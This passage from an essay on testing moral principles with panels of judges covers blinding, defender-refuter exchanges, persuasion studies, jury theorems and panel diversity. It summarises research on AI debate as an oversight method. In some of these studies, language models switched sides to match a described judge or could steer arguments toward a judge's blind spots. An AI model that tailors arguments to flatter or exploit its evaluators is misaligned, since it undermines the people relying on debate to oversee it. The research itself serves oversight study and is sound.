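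The informed group doesn't need the story, so it can work from the list of facts. A sentence about the fisherman "being killed" doesn't affect whether five is more than one. Members of this group will probably guess what the organiser hopes for, so it matters that they answer before they know the verdict.

The danger is easiest to see when the principle is unclear. Suppose the noise is certain to get the fisherman killed, but if Carl stays quiet there is only a 15% chance that the shark will attack the five swimmers, in which case it will kill them all. Staying quiet then leads to 5 × 0.15 = 0.75 expected deaths, fewer than the one death caused by the noise. Carl should stay quiet if the principle is to minimise expected deaths, but make the noise if it is to avoid the worst possible outcome. An informed group that already knew the judges had rejected the noise could protect the principle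 by choosing the first reading or refute it by choosing the second. When members of the group disagree about the reading, the organiser should ask for a more precise principle before using the case.

The argument for dividing the work this way is inferred from the experiments on demand and allegiance, none of which tested this division. Dividing the work also adds cost, though a principle as simple as counting lives needs only a small informed group.

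### How blinding fails

Judges may work out the purpose for themselves. Among Mummolo and Peterson's respondents who received no information, 33% picked the correct hypothesis from a list of six or seven. Some of these were lucky. If everyone who didn't know chose at random from a list of m options, then

share who knew = (share correct − 1/m) / (1 − 1/m)

With six or seven options, this gives about 20%. People rarely choose completely at random, so the figure is only approximate.

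A panel's judges have more evidence of a case's purpose than those respondents did. A judge who reads thirty stories in a row about killing one person to save several will soon suspect that the organiser is interested in that trade-off. The organiser can make the pattern harder to see by mixing in cases that test other principles. Including some where most people would probably accept what the principle requires also makes it harder to infer that the organiser always wants judges to reject it. Ethicists may still recognise that the shark case resembles the trolley problem and know which theories it challenges.

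Blinding does not remove misleading features from the text itself. Judges who know nothing about the principle, the organiser or the generator can still all react to the words "being killed". Strickland and Suben's raters were in this position. The organiser still needs matched framings and counterbalanced orders, since a blinded panel may be unanimous only because everyone read the same misleading sentence.

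There is also a conflict between blinding and letting judges hear someone defend the principle, since a defender can hardly avoid mentioning it.

### Asking judges what they thought the test was for

After the judges' last verdict, the organiser should ask them what they thought the study was testing. An open question should come first, because a list of possible purposes can suggest one that hadn't occurred to them. A multiple-choice question like Mummolo and Peterson's can follow, with several plausible alternatives. If 40% of judges choose the correct purpose from six options, the share who knew it is about 28% by the formula above.

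Organisers can also ask judges which verdict they thought the organiser wanted. A judge who never identifies the principle may still have sensed that the organiser hoped for rejection, and one who guesses the wrong principle may have adjusted her answers to suit it. If 60% thought the organiser wanted rejection and 10% acceptance, the blinding failed in the way that matters most, even if nobody named saving the most lives as the principle.

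If judges who guessed the purpose correctly give different verdicts from the others, the reason may be that they are more attentive or know more philosophy. Judges may also infer the purpose from their own answers, deciding that the organiser wanted rejection because they rejected so many cases. Mummolo and Peterson avoided this second problem by using people's guesses about one experiment to divide them into groups for the next.

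A randomised test is better. De Quidt and colleagues deliberately push people in both directions and measure how far they move. For Carl's case, the organiser would randomly split 200 extra judges into two equal groups. One group would be told that the organiser expects people who read those instructions to agree more than they normally would that Carl ought to make the noise. The other would be told that the organiser expects them to agree less. De Quidt and colleagues argue that both statements can be true, because each refers only to people who read those instructions. If 62% reject the act under the first statement and 68% under the second, demand is unlikely to explain the majority. Even the lower figure, with a margin of error of about 9.5 points, has a range that stays just above half. If the figures were 46% and 54%, the organiser should treat the case as unresolved.

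This test assumes that the stated expectation is a stronger cue than any the ordinary judges picked up, and that few people do the opposite of what they think the researcher wants. To check for such people, De Quidt and colleagues asked participants in two money games to shift their choices in a particular direction as a favour. About 65% did so, 30% didn't change their choices and 5% went the other way. Philosophers who hear that an organiser expects them to agree may be more likely to do the opposite.

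### Telling judges afterwards

Organisers can withhold the purpose without lying by telling judges at the start that they will explain it at the end. Some researchers use false cover stories instead. Mummolo and Peterson call some of this deception ethically questionable and doubt that it is needed to prevent demand effects. It can also backfire, because people who expect researchers to mislead them try to work out the study's real purpose.

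Once the verdicts are in, the organiser should tell judges which principle was under test, who wrote the cases and who stands to gain. Judges have an interest in knowing what their verdicts will support, and some will object to that use. They can also help find errors. A judge who learns that the shark case had two versions with different endings may realise that the ending she read influenced her verdict, and the organiser can then check other cases that use the same phrase.

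Disclosure can sometimes remove a bias. De Quidt and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Small, Loewenstein and Slovic of the identifiable victim effect, the tendency to give more to help one identified person than to help people described only by statistics. The effect disappeared when the researchers told participants about it. A warning that names make victims more vivid might similarly help judges who have read a version that gives the fisherman a name, though the study concerned giving, not verdicts on cases. The organiser can give such a warning before the final disclosure because it explains an irrelevant feature without revealing the principle.

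Judges may want to change their verdicts after they learn the purpose of a case. The organiser should record the new verdicts and the reasons for them, but keep the blinded ones unchanged. A utilitarian who withdraws her rejection on learning that it counts against utilitarianism may have noticed a mistake, or she may be protecting her theory. The next round of cases against the same principle needs new judges, because the organiser can't blind the first group to that principle again.

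## Giving the principle a defender against each refutation

Judges can't hear a principle defended without learning which principle the case tests. An organiser who wants both a blinded verdict and a defence can collect the verdict first and hold the defence afterwards. The defence matters because a search for cases keeps whatever makes judges reject an act. The cases it produces therefore favour the refuter, and judges hear only that side until a defender replies.

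### The exchange step by step

The exchange takes time, so the organiser should save it for cases that have survived the checks on framing and order. For the shark case, it would run as follows:

1. Each judge reads the story without knowing the principle, and records whether Carl ought to make the noise and how confident they are.
2. The refuter states the principle and the clash. If one ought to do what saves the most lives, Carl ought to make the noise. But he ought not to, because the noise would kill a man the shark was not threatening.
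3. The defender answers, and says which kind of answer it is.
4. The refuter replies once, and then the defender replies once.
5. Each judge answers the question about Carl again and says which statement, if any, changed their mind.

Keeping both verdicts lets the organiser see people's first reaction to the case and what they think after hearing objections. Only some of the panel should read the exchange, because judges who have read it can no longer be blind to the principle.

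### Four answers a defender can give

Only one of the defender's four main answers depends on persuading the judges. Other people can check the rest.

| Answer | What the defender says about Carl | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| The principle doesn't imply that verdict | The principle is about rescuing people, not killing them | The informed group rereads the agreed wording |
| The case is underdescribed | Perhaps the fisherman could have got away | New judges read a version that fills the gap |
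| The reaction follows an irrelevant feature | Judges reacted to the words "being killed" | New judges read a matched case without those words |
| The verdict is right despite the reaction | Carl ought to make the noise, however bad that feels | The judges weigh the reasons on both sides |

Denying the implication is a weak answer, since five is more than one and the story leaves no doubt about who would die. The principle "one ought to do what saves the most lives" has no exception for killing, and a defender who adds one is defending a different principle. The organiser should record the refutation of the original and test the new version separately, because an amendment that handles one case may fail in another. The new version might say that, among acts that kill nobody, one ought to choose the act that saves the most lives. Carl should then stay quiet, but the agent in Switch should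 also leave the boxcar alone, even though participants who read that case first in the 2015 experiment rated diverting it on the good side of the scale.

Every story leaves something out, so a defender can always call a case underdescribed. The organiser should accept this answer only if the defender names the missing fact and explains why it matters. For example, a judge might imagine that the fisherman could have climbed out in time, so Carl could have saved everyone by warning him before making the noise. That judge might reject the noise without objecting to the principle. To test this, the organiser can add a sentence saying that the fisherman has no way to escape, and give the new version to judges who haven't read the exchange. The defender's answer fails if these judges still reject the noise.

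To show that a reaction depends on an irrelevant feature, the defender needs a matched case that changes only that feature. Horvath and Wiegmann's two endings are already a matched pair, and laypeople agreed less when the ending was about the killing. So if a lay panel has read only that ending, the defender has good grounds to argue that its reaction depends on an irrelevant feature.

A case with an added detail should be compared with two other versions, one without the detail and one with a neutral detail in its place. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) reports that negative but irrelevant details made models more likely to blame everyone involved in an everyday dispute, compared with both neutral details and no added detail. Without the neutral version, the extra length might have explained the change. The subjects were language models, but the design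 would work equally well with people. If a generated variant mentions the fisherman's daughter, one matched case can leave her out and another can replace her with a remark about the weather. The two sides should agree beforehand on whether she is irrelevant.

The remaining answer is to accept what the principle requires, which philosophers call biting the bullet. A defender can give this answer in any case, so the defender also needs a reason that doesn't just repeat the principle. For example, the defender might ask the judges to imagine six people who don't yet know which of them will be the fisherman. If each is equally likely to be in any of the six positions, each has a five-in-six chance of surviving if Carl makes the noise and a one-in-six chance if he stays quiet, so all of them would have reason to want him to make it.

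The refuter has two good replies. The fisherman never entered such a lottery, and the same reasoning would allow the surgeon to kill a healthy visitor for his organs, since there too five people live and one dies. The defender must then either accept the surgeon's act or point to a difference between the cases. Even a successful argument might show only that Carl is permitted to make the noise, whereas the principle says that he ought to.

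### Debate compared with a single adviser

The closest evidence that a defender helps comes from experiments in which language models debate factual questions. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a judge decides between them. The method depends on the assumption that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

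Early results on debate were mixed, as Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recount in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that short debates did not help people answer questions about a text they couldn't read in full. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debate helped when only the debaters could read the text. That same year, Kenton and colleagues found that when the debaters had no such advantage, debate was not consistently better than having the judge answer directly.

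More recent experiments compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one assigned answer. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The judges decided whether claims about the disease were true, both before and after three rounds of argument from the language model GPT-4o. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% in 448 debate sessions, and went from 61.4% to 60.0% in 448 consultancy sessions, where the adviser argued for the right answer about half the time.

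In 140 of the consultancy sessions, the judge began with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one. Judges kept the right answer in only 49% of these. Judges with mainstream beliefs switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 23% of all consultancy sessions, compared with 9% of debates. Sceptical judges' final accuracy was less than five points higher in debates than in consultancy, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

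A panel that hears only from the refuter is in much the same position as those judges. It may reach a sound verdict on its own and then abandon it because of an argument that nobody answers.

Carro and colleagues used ten technical topics that most people know little about, such as mirror life, and balanced the groups so that about half the judges began with a false general belief. Each judge read one debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, which each took three turns of up to 100 words. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and went from 51.3% to 48.8% in the consultancy condition.

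The gain from debate was statistically significant, but the judges started below the 50% expected from guessing and finished at 57.6%, not far above it. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 judges, which would put the margin of error around the final score at about ten points. The experiment is therefore better evidence that debate corrects some mistaken beliefs than that it makes judges reliable.

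Model judges had mixed results. Reading the debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though this drop was not significant. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. An organiser who replaces human judges with models to save money can't assume that a defender will help the models too.

### What carries over to moral verdicts

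In these experiments, debaters could tell judges things the judges didn't know. Rahman and colleagues' debaters cited reference sources, and Carro and colleagues suggest that debate may help most when it supplies information the judge lacks, rather than when it must change an existing belief. A defender of the principle has little new information to supply, because the organiser has stipulated the facts about Carl and the judges have already read them.

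The gains in accuracy are therefore most relevant to answers that someone can check, such as whether the principle makes an exception for killing or whether the story gives the fisherman a way out. A judge can miss the right answer to such a question, and an opponent can point it out. The experiments give much less support to the answer that Carl ought to make the noise after all. If a debate moves judges from rejecting the noise to accepting it, there is no answer key to show whether the debate corrected or misled them.

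Protection from one-sided presentation may carry over better, because it doesn't require new information. The refuter will dwell on the fisherman and the defender on the five swimmers, so judges who hear both get two opposing frames. In *Political Preference Formation*, Druckman (2004) found that framing effects shrank, and often disappeared, when people also met the opposing frame or discussed the problem with others who had read it. His participants were people misled by wording rather than by a false claim, though they weren't judging refutations of a moral principle.

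*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) used questions closer to those a panel faces. Four language models debated 145 questions without known answers, drawn from a pool of mostly moral dilemmas, and a fifth, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged the debates. The researchers could count which side won each debate, but not how often the better answer won. The judge chose the same answer to a given question in about 85% of debates, whichever models were arguing, which suggests that its existing views strongly influenced its verdicts. If people are similar, most second verdicts will repeat the first, and a defender will make the most difference when the panel is almost evenly split.

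### Assigned and sincere defenders

When most of the panel rejects the noise, the defender's job resembles that of a devil's advocate, who argues against a group's preferred view whether or not they believe what they say. In *Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making*, Schwenk (1990) pooled experiments on this role and found that people made better decisions after hearing a devil's advocate than after unopposed advice from an expert. This agrees with the later comparisons of debate and consultancy.

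Sincere opposition may work even better. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) compared three kinds of assigned devil's advocate with a person who really disagreed with the group. The sincere dissenter improved the group's thinking more than any of the assigned advocates did. Neither this study nor Schwenk's review measured whether people reached better verdicts on moral cases.

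In the 2025 experiment by Carro and colleagues, all four language models were more persuasive when they defended the position they had favoured before the debate. Yet when another model compared single arguments without knowing which ones matched the writer's own view, it tended to prefer the ones that contradicted that view, especially for clarity and relevance. An organiser who picks a defender by comparing writing samples could therefore pick the less persuasive one.

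It makes sense to recruit a defender who accepts the principle, and to assign the role only if nobody does. But a sincere defender, like a paid expert, has a stake in the result and may never admit defeat. The organiser should let defenders concede a case without penalty, or they will answer every refutation, even when their answers are poor.

Neither advocate should know the judges' first verdicts or their views on ethics. When Carro and colleagues let the models choose a side and described a judge likely to disagree with them, the models often switched to the judge's side. A defender with the same information could choose the one of the four answers that the judges would like most, rather than the best-supported one. In their 2026 experiment, Carro and colleagues did not tell the debaters what the judges believed. They also told each debater to follow one coherent line of reasoning, so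 that it could not exploit ambiguous wording. A panel can adapt this rule by holding the defender to one reading of the principle in every case.

When a language model defends the principle, the organiser should start a new conversation for each case and include the agreed reading of the principle every time. If one conversation covers many cases, the model's defence in the thirtieth may depend on the arguments in the previous 29. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) had pairs of models debate moral dilemmas and safety questions for ten rounds. Afterwards, GPT-5's stated beliefs had shifted in 54.7% of cases and Claude 4 Sonnet's in 24.9%.

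### Whether a skilled defender can save a false principle

A persuasive enough defender might talk judges out of a sound refutation. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026) found that one-sided arguments often changed people's moral verdicts. They asked 130 people about diverting a trolley with a switch and about pushing a man off a footbridge. Each person then read aloud a ChatGPT argument for the opposite verdict and answered again. About 32% reversed their verdict on the switch and 37% on the footbridge.

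Some participants would have changed their minds anyway. In Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study of stability, 14% of ratings crossed the midpoint after about a week without any argument. The argument or the setting might explain the remaining difference of roughly 20 percentage points. The setting may have contributed, since an experimenter reminded participants of their first answer before showing them an argument against it. The study also had no group that read arguments by people, so it can't show that an AI system was more persuasive than a person.

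In both dilemmas, people who found the decision difficult were more likely to reverse it. In the switch dilemma, people who were less confident in their first answer were also more likely to do so. This is a particular concern in close cases, which a search tends to collect. The organiser can use the confidence ratings from the first step to check whether the defender is mainly persuading judges who were unsure.

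Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, found that a chatbot could raise or lower people's moral ratings. Fifty-three people rated how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale. The chatbot then tried to lower ratings above the midpoint and raise those below it. Among the 47 people who returned two weeks later, the average of the initially high ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.0 right after the conversation and to 6.8 at the follow-up. The average of the initially low ratings, which came from only 26 people, rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7. Extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle when people answer again, which would produce the same pattern. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this out, but the sample is small.

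The largest of these studies, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared how well AI systems and people could win others over to positions on British policy. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the issues and prepared for them. Conversations with AI systems still moved opinion 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale. Among people who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the different groups of human persuaders.

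Suppose that 60% of a panel rejects the noise and a defender, speaking without an opponent, changes the minds of 48% of those judges. If nobody moves the other way, rejection falls to

60% × (1 − 0.48) ≈ 31%

With human defenders at 24% to 34%, it falls to between 40% and 46%. In either case the majority disappears, whether or not the principle is true. Moral cases may be harder or easier to argue about than British policy, so the figures are only illustrative, but they show that an organiser should worry about any unopposed defender, human or machine. A refuter with no opponent could use the same methods to make a false refutation succeed.

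A refuter who replies offers some protection, but none of these three studies gave the persuader an opponent. Even in a fair contest, the wrong side can have an advantage if its case is easier to make. For example, "Carl would be killing an innocent man" is easier to understand than the argument about six people who don't know their positions, and would be even if that argument were sound.

### Word limits, simultaneous statements and swapped sides

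Equal word limits are the best-supported remedy. The AI systems in Hackenburg and colleagues' study averaged 294 words per message and replied almost at once, while the elite debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held an AI system to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had spent hours practising against the AI system that had beaten them. The researchers changed length and speed together, so it isn't clear how much each contributed, but only length should matter in a written exchange that judges read at their own pace.

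The limit removed the AI system's advantage, but the system still shifted opinion about as much as the coached debaters, who shifted it by 9.7 points.

Word limits may work partly by limiting claims. Hackenburg and colleagues counted about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation from the unrestricted systems and about 12 from the restricted ones. Across 13 groups of conversations, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. These percentages come from correlations between group averages, so they don't prove that extra claims caused the persuasion. But they give an organiser good reason to restrict the number of claims, especially since listeners could barely tell when a partner's claims were false.

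For each case, the defender should give one main answer in, say, 100 words, and the refuter should have the same limit. Neither side should be able to introduce facts about Carl that aren't on the agreed list. Someone from the informed group can remove any such claims before the judges read the exchange. A defender who thinks a missing fact matters can call the case underdescribed, and the organiser can test that answer with a new version of the case.

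The five-step exchange above also gives the defender the last word, which may be an advantage. In some debates in the 2025 experiment by Carro and colleagues, the second speaker could read and answer what the first had just said. Each pairing of models had 290 of these sequential debates. If position made no difference, the second speaker would rarely win more than 162 of them. In five of the six pairings, the second speaker won significantly more than half. The judge was a single language model, so the size of the advantage may be different for people.

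To remove this advantage, the organiser can give both advocates the case, the principle and a one-sentence statement of the clash. The advocates write their opening statements at the same time, exchange them, and then write their replies at the same time. Judges still read one statement before the other, so half of them should see the refuter's first and half the defender's. The drawback is that neither side can answer the other's reply.

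Judges should also record their second verdicts before they hear what other judges think. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, had language models assign blame in 1,000 everyday dilemmas and discuss their disagreements. When the models answered simultaneously, GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict in no more than 3.1% of dilemmas. When they answered in turn, earlier verdicts strongly influenced GPT-4.1's own. The procedure may also affect how readily some people change their verdicts.

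Swapping the advocates' sides shows whether a result depends on their skill. Suppose Ana refutes and Ben defends for half the judges, and they change places for the other half. If 64% of judges reject the noise after Ana refutes it and 48% do after Ben refutes it, the 16-point gap suggests that Ana is the better advocate, provided the groups are large enough to rule out chance. A majority rejects the noise only when Ana refutes it, so the organiser should mark the case as unresolved, as when different framings or orders give different results.

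Swapping sides requires each person to argue for a side they may not believe in, which loses the benefit of sincere opposition. An organiser with enough volunteers can instead use several pairs of sincere advocates and see whether the result changes from pair to pair. Language models are easier to swap, because two copies of one model are equally skilled in general. But a model may not be equally persuasive on both sides, since models argue better for what they already favour. If a copy does better as refuter than as defender, the difference could come from that preference or the strength of the case.

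### When judges change their minds

As with framings, a randomly chosen group should judge the case twice without reading the exchange, so the organiser can subtract the changes that would have happened anyway.

If a clear majority rejects the noise both before and after a fair exchange, the refutation is much stronger, because it has survived the best objection the defender could find. If the majority disappears, the organiser should find out which answer was responsible. If judges now say they were reacting to the words "being killed", the organiser can test that claim by giving new judges a matched case without those words. If the new judges reject the noise just as often, the refutation stands, even though the defender persuaded the first judges.

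When judges change their minds because they now accept the verdict, the organiser can test the reason they were given. Judges who were convinced by the argument about six people in unknown positions should also consider the surgeon's case. If they reject the killing there and can't point to a relevant difference, they haven't really accepted the argument, and it can't save the principle. If they can point to a difference, such as that the surgeon would be using the visitor's body, they have an explanation of why Carl's case is different, which the refuter can challenge.

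A later verdict can also help separate a lasting change of view from the immediate effect of a speech. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months later. Among those who answered, the AI systems' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Teng and colleagues found no such decline, but they waited only two weeks. A panel can rarely wait months, and judges may forget good arguments as well as bad ones. If rejection returns to its earlier level after a delay, the organiser should reopen the case and ask the judges whether they have found a fault in the defender's argument or only forgotten it.

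## Panel diversity, size and the rule for combining verdicts

A majority vote is the obvious way to combine the judges' verdicts, and the best-known argument for it is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. But the same mathematics implies that a majority can be much less reliable than a single judge, and a manipulative case can create the conditions in which this happens.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

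Suppose that an odd number of judges choose between two verdicts, one of which is right. The theorem has two conditions: each judge is right more often than not, and the judges err independently, so one judge's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. A majority is then more likely to be right than any single judge, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the panel grows. If n judges are each right with probability p, the chance that the majority is right is

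Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

summed over every k from (n + 1)/2 to n, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k judges out of n.

We can call a verdict on a moral case right if careful judges would reach it when uninfluenced by irrelevant features. Suppose they would agree that Carl ought to make the noise, so the shark case doesn't count against the principle. Suppose also that each judge on the panel has a 70% chance of agreeing when the wording is plain, and that a misleading phrase lowers that chance to 40%.

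| Number of judges | Majority is right with plain wording | Majority is right with the misleading phrase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% |
| 3 | 78% | 35% |
| 11 | 92% | 25% |
| 101 | More than 99.9% | 2% |

With the misleading phrase, each judge is wrong more often than not, so a larger panel is more likely to reach the wrong verdict. A panel of 101 would wrongly count the case against the principle about 98% of the time, and the organiser would probably trust it more because of its size.

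Across a whole batch, the judges' errors are not independent either. Suppose that 90% of the harmless cases have plain wording and 10% contain the phrase, and that each judge is right in 67% of cases on average. A panel of 101 judges would be right about 90% of the time, because it would get nearly all the plain cases right and nearly all the cases with the phrase wrong. Putting the 67% average into the formula would give a figure of more than 99.9%. A larger panel would do no better, and a search that keeps successful cases would collect the ones the panel gets wrong.

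### Why adding similar judges achieves little

*SLMJury*, a study of small language models as judges, gives a formula for how shared errors limit a panel. If K judges each have an error rate of ε, and ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, then

variance of the share of judges who err = ε(1 − ε) × [1 + (K − 1)ρ] / K

When the judges' errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), the variance of their average shrinks towards zero as the panel grows. When the errors are perfectly correlated (ρ = 1), adding judges doesn't reduce the variance. Between these extremes, the average of K judges is as precise as the average of K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ) independent judges. With a correlation of 0.3, for example, 11 judges are as precise as 2.75 independent ones, and adding more judges can't raise that figure above about 3.3.

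The best measurements of such correlations come from panels of language models. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports correlations of 0.66 to 0.97 in panels that used a single model. Mixing models from different families did not make the errors independent when every model received the same instructions. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best panel of three scored 89.61%, 0.06 percentage points above the best single judge. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared three language models with a different kind of automated judge. On 83 questions that this judge confidently got wrong, the median of the three models' answers was the same wrong answer 82 times.

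Human judges probably differ from one another more than copies of a model do, so their errors may be less correlated. But judges who read the same sentence about the fisherman still share a source of error.

Voudouris (2026), in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, applies this to debates between AI systems. He argues that debaters can steer their arguments towards a judge's blind spots, and proposes a jury of human judges as a partial remedy. Juries help when their members' errors are relatively uncorrelated, but can amplify a bias that the members share. The argument is theoretical, but the same mathematics applies to a search for moral cases.

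### Judges who differ in what misleads them

Suppose the misleading phrase affects only five judges on a panel of 11. Those five each have a 40% chance of being right, while the other six each still have a 70% chance. The majority is then right 68% of the time, compared with 25% when all 11 are susceptible. With 50 susceptible judges out of 101, the majority is right about 86% of the time.

If a share s of the judges is susceptible, the average chance of being right is

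0.7 − 0.3s

The judges' average chance of being right is above one half as long as fewer than two thirds of them are susceptible. A larger panel with the same mixture then does better. If more than two thirds are susceptible, a large enough panel will almost always be wrong, however varied its members are in other respects, so diversity protects a panel only when the judges differ in what misleads them.

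### Culture, outlook and training

Culture is one likely source of such differences. For *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018), Edmond Awad and colleagues collected 40 million decisions about dilemmas facing self-driving cars, from people in 233 countries and territories. They found three broad clusters of countries with different preferences. MIT News reports that people in the southern cluster were more inclined to spare the young over the elderly, especially compared with people in the eastern cluster. Age, education, gender, income and political or religious views made no marked difference. A panel that varied only in those characteristics might therefore have much the same preferences, at least about self-driving cars.

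Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, used the same website to ask 70,000 people about Switch, Loop and Footbridge, in which someone pushes a large man off a bridge to stop the trolley. Averaged across countries, 81% chose the sacrifice in Switch, 72% in Loop and 51% in Footbridge. The website showed the dilemmas in random order, and the ranking was the same in every country. But support varied considerably between countries, and the gap between Loop and Footbridge varied more than the gap between Switch and Loop. The participants chose to visit the website, and about a third were young, college-educated men, so the figures don't represent whole populations.

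Other comparisons found the same ranking. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, describes a study by Bago and colleagues that found more support for sacrifice in Switch than in Footbridge in all 45 countries tested. *Sociocultural Influences on Moral Judgments* (Arutyunova, Alexandrov and Hauser, 2016) surveyed 659 people in Russia, the United States, Britain and Canada about cases in which one death saves five people. Both Russian and Western participants judged harmful actions less permissible than harmful omissions, and harm as a means less permissible than harm as a side effect.

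An international panel is therefore likely to share some reactions. People in all these countries may be recognising a morally relevant difference between Switch and Footbridge, or they may all be making the same mistake, which recruiting from more of these countries would not correct. Awad and colleagues suggest that the universal ranking reflects basic cognitive processes, although *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* points out that they give no supporting evidence. Even if they are right, a basic cognitive process can be sound or biased.

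These studies also compare people's verdicts on different dilemmas, not how much a phrase changes those verdicts. Japanese and American judges could differ widely on Footbridge and still both react to the words "being killed". None of these results shows that cultural diversity protects a panel against misleading wording, though it may.

A mixture of moral outlooks has a clearer but more limited benefit. If half the panel accepts utilitarianism and half rejects it, neither side can decide every close case alone. A misleading phrase could still bias both halves in the same direction. Professional training may protect judges from some errors, such as the one in the shark case that Horvath and Wiegmann found in laypeople but not in ethicists. Wording about lives saved or lost influenced both groups, so mixing laypeople and ethicists wouldn't remove that error.

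The most direct approach is to measure susceptibility. *SLMJury* notes that choosing judges with different errors would require knowing who errs on which question, and organisers don't know that when they put a panel to work. They can learn some of this by testing recruits on matched pairs of texts that differ only in ways everyone agrees are irrelevant. For example, an organiser could give recruits ten pairs that differ in valence and ten that differ in vividness, with a week between the two texts in each pair.

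A single recruit's results would be noisy. In Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study, about 14% to 16% of ratings crossed the midpoint even though only names had changed, so a recruit could easily switch on one or two of ten pairs by chance. Pooling the results by group would be more informative. If vivid details change nurses' verdicts less often than students', and valence changes both groups' verdicts equally often, adding nurses to a student panel should make the panel less sensitive to vividness but not to valence.

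### What diverse groups contribute to a discussion

Diversity may also help by changing how a group talks. Sommers (2006), in *On Racial Diversity and Group Decision Making*, asked all-White and racially mixed mock juries to deliberate on the trial of a Black defendant. The mixed juries exchanged a wider range of information. White jurors cited more facts and made fewer errors on mixed juries than on all-White ones, so Black jurors' contributions don't fully explain the difference.

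However, The Brown Daily Herald's *Diversity leads to more thorough group decision-making, study finds* (2006) reports that the two kinds of jury reached similar final verdicts. The experiment had only 29 juries, 14 of them all-White, so it could have missed quite a large difference in verdicts. A trial also gives jurors many facts to remember and compare, whereas the shark case fits in a paragraph. A mixed panel's discussion may be most useful for noticing what the paragraph leaves out, such as whether the fisherman could have got away.

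Advocates of diversity often cite a theorem that Lu Hong and Scott Page published in 2004. It concerns people who take turns looking for the best answer to a problem, each improving on the last person's answer until they get stuck. The theorem assumes that everyone gets stuck sometimes, but that for every wrong answer there is some type of person who can improve on it. Under these and some further conditions, a large enough group drawn at random from a huge pool will almost certainly beat an equally large group of the pool's best individual performers.

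The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in 2014 that the theorem has little mathematical content, because its conclusion follows almost immediately from how it sets up the two groups. If the pool is large enough, the group of top performers consists of copies of the best performer, who all get stuck at the same answers. A large random group contains every type, so by assumption somebody can always improve on a wrong answer.

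The theorem would not justify a diverse moral panel even without Thompson's objection. It assumes that everyone can recognise a better answer once somebody proposes it, but moral judges may disagree about whether a new verdict is better. It also assumes that the members will never all get stuck on the same wrong answer, but a manipulative case may cause this, and the organiser can't assume it won't.

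### Voting separately or after discussion

Carro and colleagues compared ways of combining judgments in their 2026 experiments on technical questions. They formed 72 groups of three from people who had read the same debate and answered separately. A majority was right in 43.1% of the groups before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. When they gave more confident judges more weight, the figures were 45.8% and 65.3%. These increases measure the effect of the debate, not of the voting rule. After the debate, weighting gave the right answer in 47 groups and a simple majority did in 45, a difference too small to favour either rule.

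The majority results fit Condorcet's theorem. In the three experiments these judges came from, individuals were right about 48% of the time before reading a debate and 59% afterwards. Voting therefore seems to have made the results worse when most judges were wrong and better when most were right. But the groups included only two thirds of these people, and the groups' percentages each have a margin of error of about 11 points.

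Discussion did not detectably improve accuracy. In one of those three experiments, people read a debate, answered, and then talked in small groups for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after. Their average confidence rose from 56 out of 100 before the debate to 71 at the end, so an organiser who relied on the judges' confidence would have overestimated the benefit of discussion.

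Carro and colleagues also tested panels of three and seven language models, some of which they had instructed to hold false beliefs. Increasing the panel size from three to seven did not significantly improve final accuracy under any rule. Discussion tended to make models conform. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, models in the minority changed their answers 25.1% of the time, versus 8.2% for those in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, models in the minority yielded 53.8% of the time.

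The pressure to conform did not favour the truth. The table shows how often minority models changed their answers when consensus was not required.

| Panel | Minority models that were right | Minority models that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three diverse models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven diverse models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

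In uniform panels, models that were right changed their verdicts during discussion more often than models that were wrong. The pattern reversed in diverse panels, but this was statistically clear only for panels of seven. Discussion also raised the accuracy of diverse panels of seven from 58.3% to 64.3%.

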